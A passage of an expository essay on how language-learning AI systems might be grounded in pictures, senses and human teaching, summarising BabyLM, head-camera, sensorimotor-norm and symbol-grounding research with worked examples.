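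Now suppose that each of the twenty sentences comes with a photograph. A cup is visible in 18 of them and a table in 15. In photographs that go with other sentences, a cup is visible 5 percent of the time and a table 60 percent of the time. Then

cup: 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and table: 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25.

When a sentence contains the word "cup", the photograph with it is 18 times as likely as usual to show a cup, but hardly more likely than usual to show a table. The learner can therefore connect the word with the right object. Most of the photographs also show the cup's handle.

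Many models make this comparison through contrastive learning. The program turns each picture and each piece of text into a vector and calculates the similarity s of every pair. For picture i, the penalty is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where sᵢᵢ is its similarity to its own text, the sum runs over all the texts in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences count. If τ is 0.07, the right text has a similarity of 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.3, the fraction is 0.90 and the penalty is 0.11. If all three have 0.3, the fraction is one third and the penalty is 1.10. Training reduces the penalty by moving pictures of cups towards "cup" and away from texts that go with other pictures.

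Zhuang and colleagues found that pictures and full sentences competed as sources of learning, although a learner with both ought to do best. In one design, the picture served as extra context for predicting the next word, and the resulting model judged how related words were almost exactly as the caption-only model did. The neighbouring words probably made most of the caption predictable, so using the picture would have improved the predictions little. In another design, the model matched each picture with a whole caption, and it learned less about words than a model that matched pictures with single words.

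Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas largely solved this problem in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024). They matched pictures only with the model's first layer, which they restricted to using at most the two preceding tokens. The later layers could still learn from the rest of the sentence. On relatedness and features, the new model beat the caption-only models at every size up to 50 million tokens, the largest they tried. When they added ordinary stories or speech to children, it also predicted that text better. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average penalty) was about 5 percent lower, so the penalty fell by about 0.05.

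The benefit in the first experiment therefore shrank partly because of flaws in the training methods. In both experiments, though, pictures helped with concrete words but not with verbs. A photograph of a cup on a table shows the cup's handle but doesn't show how someone pours from it.

### A test that can detect what pictures teach

The two cup learners would do equally well on a grammar test that compares "the cup is" with "the cup are". Only a question about something visible, such as the handle, would show a difference between them, and few of BabyLM's tests include such questions. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) looked for knowledge of visible details in models that had read about 10 million words.

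A language model normally starts training with random numbers as the embedding of each token. Bylinina replaced some of them with numbers derived from pictures. For each word used to label part of a photograph in four public collections, a vision program turned the labelled parts into vectors, and the average of these vectors became the word's starting embedding. The model then trained only on text. About a tenth of the different words in the text were among these labels, but they were common words that made up 85 percent of the running text.

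Grammar scores did not consistently improve. On COMPS, the models with a visual start beat the matching text-only models in all nine set-ups, by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Bylinina then rebuilt a test from *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) in which a model has to rank, for example, "A cucumber is green" above "A dune is green". The visual start raised accuracy by 2.2 to 2.9 points across three repetitions, and the advantage lasted from the first million words to the end of training. The gain was largest for colours.

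This is a small benefit, and Bylinina could not show that it came from the words with visual embeddings. Those words are also more frequent, and when frequency was equal, test pairs with them improved about as much as pairs without them. To separate the two explanations, Bylinina tried generating pictures for 1,155 rarer words, but several words had to share each scene and ended up with nearly identical embeddings. Training changed the embeddings almost completely, but the pictures still had some effect. At the end of training, the pattern of similarities among the embeddings correlated with the original pattern at 0.31, compared with 0.10 in a text-only model.

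The contest's overall score is a poor guide to this benefit. On the 2026 leaderboard in July, the visual start raised the score from 37.91 to 39.63. The version with the generated pictures reached 40.62, although those pictures added nothing on the tests of visible properties. Bylinina warns that the human-likeness part of the score depends largely on the ages at which children learn words. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that in the previous year's contest, that part counted only one to five words for the models it tested.

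Bylinina's method would suit a supervised upbringing, because the pictures come only once, before the learner starts to read. A caregiver who looked at each of the 563,000 labelled picture parts for two seconds would finish in about eight working weeks. But the vision programs had already learned from other images, which the caregiver would not have checked.

### From captions to a child's day

Captions describe their pictures, but parents often talk about things a child isn't looking at. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn words under these conditions. They used 61 hours of recordings from a head camera that a child wore from time to time between the ages of six and 25 months. Those 61 hours were about 1 percent of the child's waking hours and contained 37,500 transcribed utterances.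 The researchers trained the model by contrastive learning to match what people said with what the camera showed.

They then gave the model a word and four frames, one of which showed the right thing. It chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time on 22 common words, where guessing would give 25 percent. When they shuffled the training pairs so that the words no longer matched the right moments, accuracy fell to 26.7 percent. The model was much worse at recognising objects outside the child's home. On pictures of single objects against a white background, it scored 34.7 percent over 64 words, while CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 99.4 percent.

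Vong and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on frames that people had labelled. They estimated that one labelled frame was worth at least seven frames with ordinary speech. An AI system might therefore need far fewer pictures if a caregiver held up a cup and said "cup", as Turing suggested in 1950, than if it learned from a camera left running.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with three children, using software to transcribe about 500 hours of video. The best models for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 percent on 41 words. Using about 3.5 times as much video of the first child raised the score on the original 22 words only a little, from 56.9 to 63.2 percent. After watching some of the recordings, the researchers suspected that the third child's model did worst because the parents often discussed things out of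 view.

Two projects try to make better use of such recordings. *Objects Before Words* (2026) follows objects through several neighbouring frames to work out when and where the named thing appears, and reports modest gains. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) trains a model in a single pass, in the order the child experienced the events. This model does much better than the 2024 method under the same restriction, but worse than the 2024 method when that method can revisit the recordings freely.

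To measure how much a child's experience differs from captions, Lin and colleagues compared the similarity of speech and pictures from the same moment with that of randomly mixed pairs. On their scale, 0 means the real pairs are no more alike than random ones, and 1 means the two groups do not overlap. Captioned pictures scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193, and 863 hours of video from young children's head cameras 0.012. Models trained on the children's video scored near chance on a new set of tests, while the same designs came close to CLIP when trained on captions.

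In the cup example, this would be like having a cup visible in only one of the twenty photographs. Cups also appear in 5 percent of the photographs that go with other sentences, so the pictures would teach the learner nothing about the word. Vong and colleagues probably got better results partly because they tested the most common words, using frames from the same child's surroundings, whereas Lin and colleagues also tested rarer words and grammar.

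These models lack a good way to learn from video. This is a bigger obstacle than the time needed for supervision, since one person could watch 863 hours of video in about five months. The recordings also leave out most of what the child did, such as reaching for the cup or pointing at it. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a separate contest for models that learn from both images and language, which will soon give researchers another way to compare methods.

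### A teacher for a small model

BabyLM's interaction track is the closest modern test of what HAL's trainer did. Its rules also resemble a text-only channel, since the teacher may send the student text or scores but not its own weights or the probabilities it gives to other words. The student may receive at most 100 million words, including everything the teacher writes, and may produce at most 100 million of its own.

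In the organisers' own model, the student reads the first 256 tokens of a passage and writes a continuation. The teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, revises the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student trains first on the revised text and then to prefer the teacher's version to its own. HAL's trainer made similar corrections by backspacing over bad characters and typing better ones. The model trained with corrections scored lower on language than the same GPT-2 design trained on plain text (54.1 against 55.4), but higher on human-likeness (20.4 against 17.1).

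*Once Upon a Time* (2025) describes the winning entry, which used scores instead of corrections. The student wrote stories, and the teacher rated them for readability, coherence and creativity. This model did slightly better than the organisers' one, although Turing's argument about "Casabianca" implies that a score should teach much less than a corrected text. The student had read 900 million words, counting repetitions, before the scoring, so the teacher only had to indicate which of the stories the student could already write were better.

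Conversation was a poor substitute for reading. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* tested models that learned from dialogue and then from a teacher's rewards. The best of them scored 56.36 percent on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50 percent and the organisers' model scored 72.16. They did better than the organisers' model at keeping track of objects in boxes, scoring 36.03 percent against 28.06. A teacher may also help in ways that BLiMP doesn't measure. Charpentier and colleagues describe an experiment by Salhan and colleagues in which a teacher's demonstrations made a small model's conversational turns more grammatical and better connected.

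These results suggest that caregivers should let the learner read first and correct it afterwards. HAL got nearly all its language from its trainer's typing, and at two hours a day the trainer would have needed almost six years to type 10 million words. Caregivers could instead choose that many words of stories and conversations by other people, read them in about four months, and save their own typing for corrections. They should not expect the corrections to improve the learner's grammar much. Using a language model as the teacher could save even more time, but the model would have learned from far more text than caregivers could check.

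Talking with the learner can also reveal what it has picked up. Choshen and colleagues report that, in work on the 2025 interaction track, models trained on the BabyLM text could produce hate speech, which made long conversations with a teacher difficult. Trhlik and colleagues later found racist and sexualised passages in the collection, and a larger share of toxic sentences than in the text used for bigger models such as BERT. The collection is small enough that a few caregivers could have read it all and caught these passages. The organisers released a cleaned version for 2026.

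## What words alone teach about sight, touch and movement

Pictures helped small models learn words for visible things when the models had only a child's amount of text, but the benefit shrank as the amount of text grew. Large language models are trained on many thousands of times more text than a child gets, so perhaps enough text can replace the senses altogether. According to two well-known arguments, no amount of text can do this.

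### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad, the cognitive scientist who recommended a robot body for HAL, made the older argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up "horse" leads only to more Chinese words, each with its own entry, and never to an actual horse. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by using what they know about the world and what people write about, as scholars have with some ancient scripts. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language.

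His remedy was to start from the senses. The learner stores copies of its sensory input, which allow it to tell one horse from another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once it has grounded some names, it can combine them. If it knows "horse" and "stripes" from experience, the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes" is enough for it to recognise the first zebra it meets. The argument therefore allows a lot of teaching by text. It rules out only a learner that gets every word from other words, as HAL and Samu both do.

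Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, where the symbol for "horse" could be any mark. A language model represents words as vectors, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "horse" ends up near "mule". Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the difficulty remains because the vectors still come entirely from text. In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad still maintains that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that they do so well partly because human language, in very large amounts, has constraints of its own that a model can exploit.

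The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the argument its most famous form in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, the octopus may get by with vague praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

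This has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. The octopus had read only the messages between two people, so it is more like Samu, with its one family, than like a model trained on much of the web.

Bender and Koller also made a claim in principle, which a system could not refute by giving good advice. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them. A system that receives only the words has no access to what the speaker intends. On this view, the islander who reads the system's advice supplies its meaning.

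But text sometimes contains clues about what its words stand for. Xie and Alanwar's review of the debate, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), describes a formal result by Merrill and colleagues about assertions, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal. If each expression's value never changes, a learner given enough assertions can reproduce what the language means. If values change with context, this can be impossible for any program. A family's conversation is full of expressions that depend on context, such as "today", "my brother" and "the red one on the table".

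### Replies to the octopus

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, gives the example of her grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Hardly any of her readers have met Jean or seen a picture of her, but they can now refer to her because they got the name from someone who knew her. People learn most names and many other words this way. A model that reads about softness also gets the word from people who have touched soft things.

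The example is weaker than it looks, because Pavlick's readers already know from experience what a woman is and probably what a grandmother is, while a text-only learner has learned no words from experience. The readers are like Harnad's learner, who has seen horses and stripes and needs only a sentence to learn what a zebra is.

Pavlick has another reply that avoids this problem. Many philosophers hold that a word's meaning is mainly the part it plays in a person's thinking. "The first baby born on 1 July 2037" means something today, although no such baby exists yet. If this is right, what matters is how a model's internal representations relate to one another, which researchers can examine. Pavlick says she is deliberately defending a minority view and concludes that the question is still open.

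Her laboratory tested one consequence of it. Someone lost in the woods who learns which way north and east are can work out south and west. Likewise, if a model has arranged the colour words correctly from text alone, a few examples should be enough to connect the whole arrangement to real colours. The researchers gave language models examples of the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, each with its position in a numerical colour space. The largest models could then often name distant colours such as navy, with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. In another experiment, a text-only model could write captions for images after a simple linear conversion turned them into input for the model. When the program that encoded the images had never been trained with language, the captions were only roughly right, such as one that described a tennis racket as a baseball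 bat.

Mollo and Millière think the debate confuses five kinds of grounding. A word can be connected to the thing it refers to, to sensations and movements, to other words, to what two speakers have in common, or to a store of facts. They regard the first, reference, as the essential one, and argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for it. They say a model needs the right causal history, which training with human feedback can provide. Suppose people reward a model for saying that snow is white and penalise it for saying that snow is green. They know the answer from looking at snow, so real snow has partly shaped the model's internal state for snow.

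By this standard, a caregiver's corrections could help a learner more than a camera would, but only if the corrections depended on the state of the world. Samu's reward depended only on the next sentence, and HAL's trainer rewarded "ball" when no ball was present.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what use this kind of grounding is if it isn't evidence of understanding. Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that models understand anything. A learner could refer to snow, in their sense, and still not know that it melts in the hand.

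### How models rate 4,442 words

None of these arguments predicts which knowledge a text-only learner will lack. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured this by giving language models the same word-rating tasks that people had done in two earlier studies.

In the first, the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and concreteness. Xu and colleagues used seven of these qualities, which they call non-sensorimotor because the questions don't mention a particular sense or body part. In the second, the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. About 4,442 words appear in both collections.

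The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, four times each. When they asked about senses and actions, the reply was that a model has no body and can't experience anything, so they asked how strongly humans experience each thing.

They compared the ratings by Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the words:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of words, d is the difference between a word's places in the two rankings, and the formula assumes no ties. Suppose people rank five words by smell as coffee, rose, pasta, book, justice, and a model ranks them as rose, coffee, book, pasta, justice. Four words each differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and unrelated rankings give a ρ of about 0.

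GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.91 for how easily people can picture a thing, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. For GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, the correlation for pleasantness was 0.90.

People don't agree perfectly with one another either, so Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people, and those people with each other. The table gives the number of qualities for which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

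| Kind of quality | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only GPT-4 had any successes with senses and actions. On taste, for example, it agreed with individual people almost exactly as well as they agreed with each other. The title's "but not sensorimotor" therefore fits the other three models much better than it fits GPT-4.

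The researchers also compared words on several qualities at once. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but people think of pasta as closer to noodles because of how it looks and tastes. The researchers calculated the distance between every two words in each person's ratings and in each model's, then compared the patterns. The OpenAI models matched people's patterns only 0.13 standard deviations less well for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor qualities, but 1.87 less well for actions. For the Google models, both gaps were more than two standard deviations.

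Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may describe their movements less often than what they see and hear, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, caregivers could write the missing descriptions for a learner that only reads. But they may not know what to write, because few people could say how far they open their fingers before they pick up a cup.

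### How much ordinary text contains

A model may have information about the senses that it doesn't use when asked for a rating. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, tested for this information directly. They collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers on the same eleven senses and actions, then used a simple regression to predict those ratings from word representations learned from text alone. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell.

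*Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) seems to show the opposite in English, but it reports average squared error, which is a worse guide to what text contains than correlation. Its errors in predicting the Lancaster ratings of 34,110 words and phrases were smallest for taste and smell and largest for sight and hearing. Squared error tends to be small when ratings vary little, and taste ratings vary little because most words have almost nothing to do with taste. In the Chinese study, a program that always predicted the average rating would have a squared error of about 0.52 for taste and 0.89 for sight, so it would look better at taste even though it used no information about the words.

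Gupta and colleagues' best programs had a little over half the overall error that guessing the average would produce. They used older and much simpler representations of words than today's chatbots do, so ordinary patterns of word use evidently contain a good deal of information about the senses. But both teams first trained their programs on thousands of human ratings, and a learner on a text channel would need similar help to connect the patterns with the senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a language model on some of the ratings improves its predictions of the rest.

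### Do models that process pictures know more?

If text-only models fall short because they lack senses, models that also learn from images should do better, at least on sight. Xu and colleagues found signs of this when they compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned only from text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities that people's ratings link most closely to sight. The strength of that link accounted for 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

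But GPT-4 was also newer and more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to separate the effects. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also mention that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4 on their ratings, and take this as support for their conclusions. DeepSeek-V3 processes only text, so its result suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without pictures.

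Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, used fairer pairs, in which developers had built the image model from the text-only one. They wrote 1,400 four-option questions. People could answer some from common descriptions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin (pineapple). Others require a person to imagine something, such as whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back. The questions had no pictures, so that text-only models could answer them too. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

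| Text-only model and its image version | Sight, text only | Sight, with images | Other senses, text only | Other senses, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA | 32.6 | 35.3 | 52.4 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B, LLaVA | 31.4 | 35.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-VL | 39.9 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B, Qwen2-VL | 52.8 | 54.5 | 86.3 | 87.5 |

Across all questions, the image versions scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. In a separate test, the researchers checked whether models represented a word for a sensation as closer to its synonym than to its opposite. The text-only model BERT got 72 percent right, and its image version, VisualBERT, got 64 percent.

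Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models on the questions, with 69 percent, while a group of seven graduate students scored 86 percent. The students' lead came entirely from the questions about sight. On hearing, touch, taste and smell, none of which Claude had, it scored 91.6 percent and the students 88 percent. On sight, the only sense for which it had any training, it scored 60 percent and the students 85 percent. The models did worst on questions about rotating or cutting written symbols, followed by questions about the body and about folding and turning shapes. They did better on questions about colour.

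These models were from 2024, and current ones may do much better. But the pattern makes sense, because plenty of people have written that pineapples are rough, while hardly anyone has written which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn. A captioned photograph doesn't show this either, because the image is still. The students probably worked out the answer by imagining the movement.

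The opposite experiment takes away the words. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested image encoders, which turn a picture into a vector. They used 1,854 kinds of object and 278 properties, such as being green, being dangerous or tasting good. For each property, they trained a simple classifier to recognise it from a model's vectors, then tested it on objects that were not in its training data. They scored each classifier on its correct answers, minus the score expected from random guessing.

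Swin-V2, trained on 14 million pictures without captions or labels, scored 47.0. The language model Gemma scored 49.8, and SigLIP, an image encoder trained with captions, scored 50.1. Image encoders with random weights scored 15.4. The trained encoders also did well on properties with no particular appearance, such as what an object is for or where it comes from.

This doesn't show that Swin-V2 had learned about taste, because a classifier can predict that a cake tastes good by recognising that it is food, and food looks different from furniture. Oneata and colleagues acknowledge this. The language models may also recognise food and infer the taste. Both kinds of model seem to learn which things belong together, and many facts follow from that. GPT-4o decided which objects had which properties, so the test may also partly measure agreement with GPT-4o.

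### What a fair comparison would require

Even the pairs of models that Yang and colleagues chose differ in more than whether they were trained on pictures. Developers turn a language model into an image model by training it further, usually on pictures with captions and with questions and answers about them. This adds new text about visible things, which could teach the model something even if the pictures were blank. The extra training may also damage what the model knew before, which would hide a real benefit of the pictures.

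The measured gain also depends on which text-only model is used for comparison. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL-7B, which had been trained to follow instructions, with the basic version of Qwen2-7B and found a gain of 1.6 percentage points. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2-7B scored lower than the basic one, so using it instead would have given a gain of 3.2 points.

A clean experiment would train two copies of one model on the same captions, questions and answers in the same order, but give one copy the right pictures and the other copy pictures that belonged to different captions. The studies with a child's amount of data came close to this when they compared models that had the same captions with and without pictures, or shuffled the camera images. Nobody has published such a test for a model of GPT-4's size, and it would be expensive, because half of the training would go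 into a copy the developer couldn't use.

### Knowing an answer and thinking of it

The newest models also differ from people when nobody tells them what to consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, abstract words such as "justice" and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind, as an earlier study had done with people. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

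The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words. They calculated the share of answers in each category for each word, then correlated the models' shares with people's. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97, but no model exceeded 0.38, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.30. Models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

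When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate words on named qualities, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level. The models therefore have much of the information but don't bring it up the way people do. Lack of a body is only one possible cause of this difference. GPT-5.4's match with people was 0.33 for senses and movement but 0.21 for word associations, which don't require a body. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, so similar training could have given them the same habits.

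This gives caregivers a reason to ask a learner specific questions. A learner that never mentions that a stove is hot may still answer correctly when asked, but a child in the kitchen needs to be warned without asking.

### What people born blind know about animals

People born blind also learn about appearances, and much of what they know must come from language. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people. The participants ranked animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out.

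Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. The researchers concluded that blind participants mostly worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. A person who knows an unfamiliar animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not whether it is white like a swan or pink like a flamingo. If blind participants had mainly memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey", colour should have been easy, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words.

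Xu and colleagues, however, cite studies in which people born with little or no sight understood colour words much as sighted people do. Someone can know that pink is closer to red than to green without knowing the colour of a particular bird.

In one respect, the language models show the reverse pattern. In Yang and colleagues' questions, colour was among the easier visual subjects and the position of the body was among the hardest. A model has probably read that elephants are grey many more times than any blind person has heard it, but a blind person can find out where the elbows go by putting both hands behind their back. Yang and colleagues point out that blind people have touch and hearing, which a language model lacks. The study of animals therefore shows how well language can make up for one missing sense in someone who has the others, but it is much weaker evidence about a learner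 that has none.

### Helen Keller's other hand

Helen Keller, Turing's example in 1950, came closer to learning from words alone. An illness at 19 months left her deaf and blind. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand with the manual alphabet, in which each finger position stands for a letter. This channel was about as narrow as HAL's, since it carried one letter at a time. For years, nearly everything Keller learned from other people came through it.

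In *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller describes how she first learned to spell "doll". She made the letters correctly through what she calls "monkey-like imitation", without knowing that they were a word or that words existed. One day, several weeks into the lessons, she kept confusing "mug" and "water". Later that day, Sullivan held one of her hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other while the water ran. Keller writes that she suddenly understood that the letters meant the cool thing flowing over her hand, and she learned many more words that day.

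As far as anyone could show, HAL never got past the stage of spelling "doll" without understanding it. Keller did when she felt a word spelled into one hand and the thing it named with the other. The narrow channel was therefore only part of her education. She could also touch, smell, taste and move, and she had invented dozens of signs for what she wanted before Sullivan arrived. She had also been able to see and hear for her first 19 months, and had kept something like the word "water" from that time. Turing was right that teaching can succeed through a narrow channel if it runs both ways. But Keller's success is evidence for giving a learner a body as well as one channel for words, which is what Harnad recommended.

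Her later life shows how convincingly a person can use words without the matching experience. At eleven, Keller wrote "The Frost King", a story in which melting jewels colour the autumn leaves. It closely resembled a published story by Margaret Canby, which someone had evidently spelled into Keller's hand years before, though she did not remember it. Readers had admired her descriptions of colours she had not seen since infancy, and they could not have told from the text that the descriptions came from someone else.

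### Facts, fine distinctions and experience

A learner that only reads can lack facts, fine judgements of similarity, or experience itself. These gaps differ in how much they matter and in what could fill them.

A caregiver can type a missing fact, like the fact that pineapples are rough, in a few seconds. But a person with a body can also produce new facts on demand, such as where their elbows are in a position nobody has ever described, and there are far too many of these to type in advance. A text-only learner would have to work them out by geometry, which is less direct but may be possible for a strong enough reasoner.

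Fine distinctions are much harder to convey one at a time. The 4,442 words that Xu and colleagues used form 9.9 million pairs. At ten seconds a pair, a caregiver would need almost 14 years of full-time work to judge how similar each pair looked, and as long again to judge smell. Rating single words is quicker, but the ratings leave out most of what people can distinguish. The Lancaster Norms record how strongly something smells and not what it smells like, so coffee and a blocked drain could receive the same rating. A model could therefore match people perfectly on these ratings and still have learned very little about smells.

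Philosophers have long asked whether experience adds anything beyond facts. In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and television. Jackson argued that when she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like, so her complete physical knowledge had left something out. He later gave up this conclusion. David Lewis and others replied that Mary gains no new fact, only new abilities, such as recognising and imagining red.

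Much of what a text-only learner lacks would show up in tests if Lewis is right, because a learner that has only read about red cannot pick out a red cup by looking. But if Jackson's original argument is correct, a learner that passed every such test might still be missing something. Adding a camera would not resolve the question, because it would only give the learner more numbers, and nobody knows whether any machine experiences red.

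## Adding description or images after training on text

Bátfai meant the single written channel to be temporary, so the gaps it leaves in the system's learning matter less if later training can fill them. Caregivers could first try to fill them with more text, which wouldn't require another channel. If that failed, they could add a second channel for pictures, but they would have to supervise the pictures too.

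### Asking a text-only model to see

The simplest fix is to add a short instruction to the prompt. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) tested this on Qwen3 models, which had learned only from text. Each model was given captions with an instruction to imagine seeing what the caption described, an instruction to imagine hearing it, or no such instruction. The model then wrote 128 tokens, and its internal activity was averaged over those tokens to produce one vector for each caption.

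They compared these vectors with those of DINOv2, a vision model trained only on pictures, which received the picture that belonged to each caption. The individual numbers mean different things in the two models, so the researchers compared neighbours instead. For each item, they listed the k items with the most similar vectors in each model:

similarity = average over all items of (number of items on both lists) / k

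If k is 10 and a caption's list shares three items with its picture's list, that pair scores 0.3. With the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures in the main test, two random lists would score about 0.01 on average.

Asking the largest Qwen3 model to see made its representations more similar to the vision model's and less similar to an audio model's. Asking it to hear had the opposite effect. One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, a fried rice dish wrapped in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours in its representations included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, the model wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the caption's neighbours were other foods.

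The improvement depended on what the model wrote. When the researchers measured its activity before it had written anything, the cues made the match worse. Removing the sensory words from its text or adding random visual words to the captions also reduced the match. Longer texts helped up to 256 tokens, but at 512 the model tended to start writing about other subjects. It could also invent things, as when it was asked to see a map of a place on Mars called Suess and speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss.

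The practical benefit was small. In one test, a model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures using only their captions. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14 percent, or about 55 more correct answers. This instruction adds no information about the world, so it can only help the model use what it has already learned from text.

### Training on people's ratings

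Caregivers could also type in what the learner lacks. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words. The ratings, from the Lancaster Norms, covered the same six senses and five kinds of action on which earlier models had matched people poorly. They fine-tuned another copy on Dutch ratings of the same concepts, but these ratings covered only the senses.

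The researchers then tested the models on 1,572 other concepts. The table shows how well the distances between words in a model's ratings correlated with the distances in people's ratings.

| Model | English words, senses and actions | Dutch words, senses only |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| After English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| After Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

Most of the improvement carried over between languages. Some also carried over from senses to actions. The Dutch ratings didn't cover actions, but they raised the match on actions from 0.105 to 0.345. The gains were uneven across the senses. The correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.83 for touch, but only from 0.36 to 0.56 for taste. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain for taste to how little people's taste ratings vary.

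The improvement did not carry over well between tasks. A third copy learned from 800 of Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about the senses. Its ratings did not improve on five of the eleven qualities, and its correlation for touch reached only 0.53. If this training had taught the model something general about touch, its ratings should have improved more.

The large gains from the ratings may therefore partly reflect practice at rating. GPT-4 had reached 0.76 for touch in the earlier study without that practice, though on different words. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, so this was not a clean test of a text-only learner.

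The method would suit a closed channel because it needs little material. A caregiver could type all 25,938 English ratings in 36 hours, at five seconds each. However, the published ratings average the answers of many people, so one family's ratings would be less reliable.

### How developers attach an image encoder

If description is not enough, developers can give a finished language model pictures. They usually start with a pretrained image encoder, which divides a picture into small squares and produces a vector v for each. A picture 224 pixels wide and high, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 16 × 16 = 256 squares.

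The language model can't use these vectors directly, because they differ in length and meaning from its token embeddings. A small network called a projector converts them. A common design is

u = W₂ g(W₁v),

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and g is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each u has the length of a token embedding. The software puts these vectors into the sequence with the tokens of the user's question, and the model then answers as usual.

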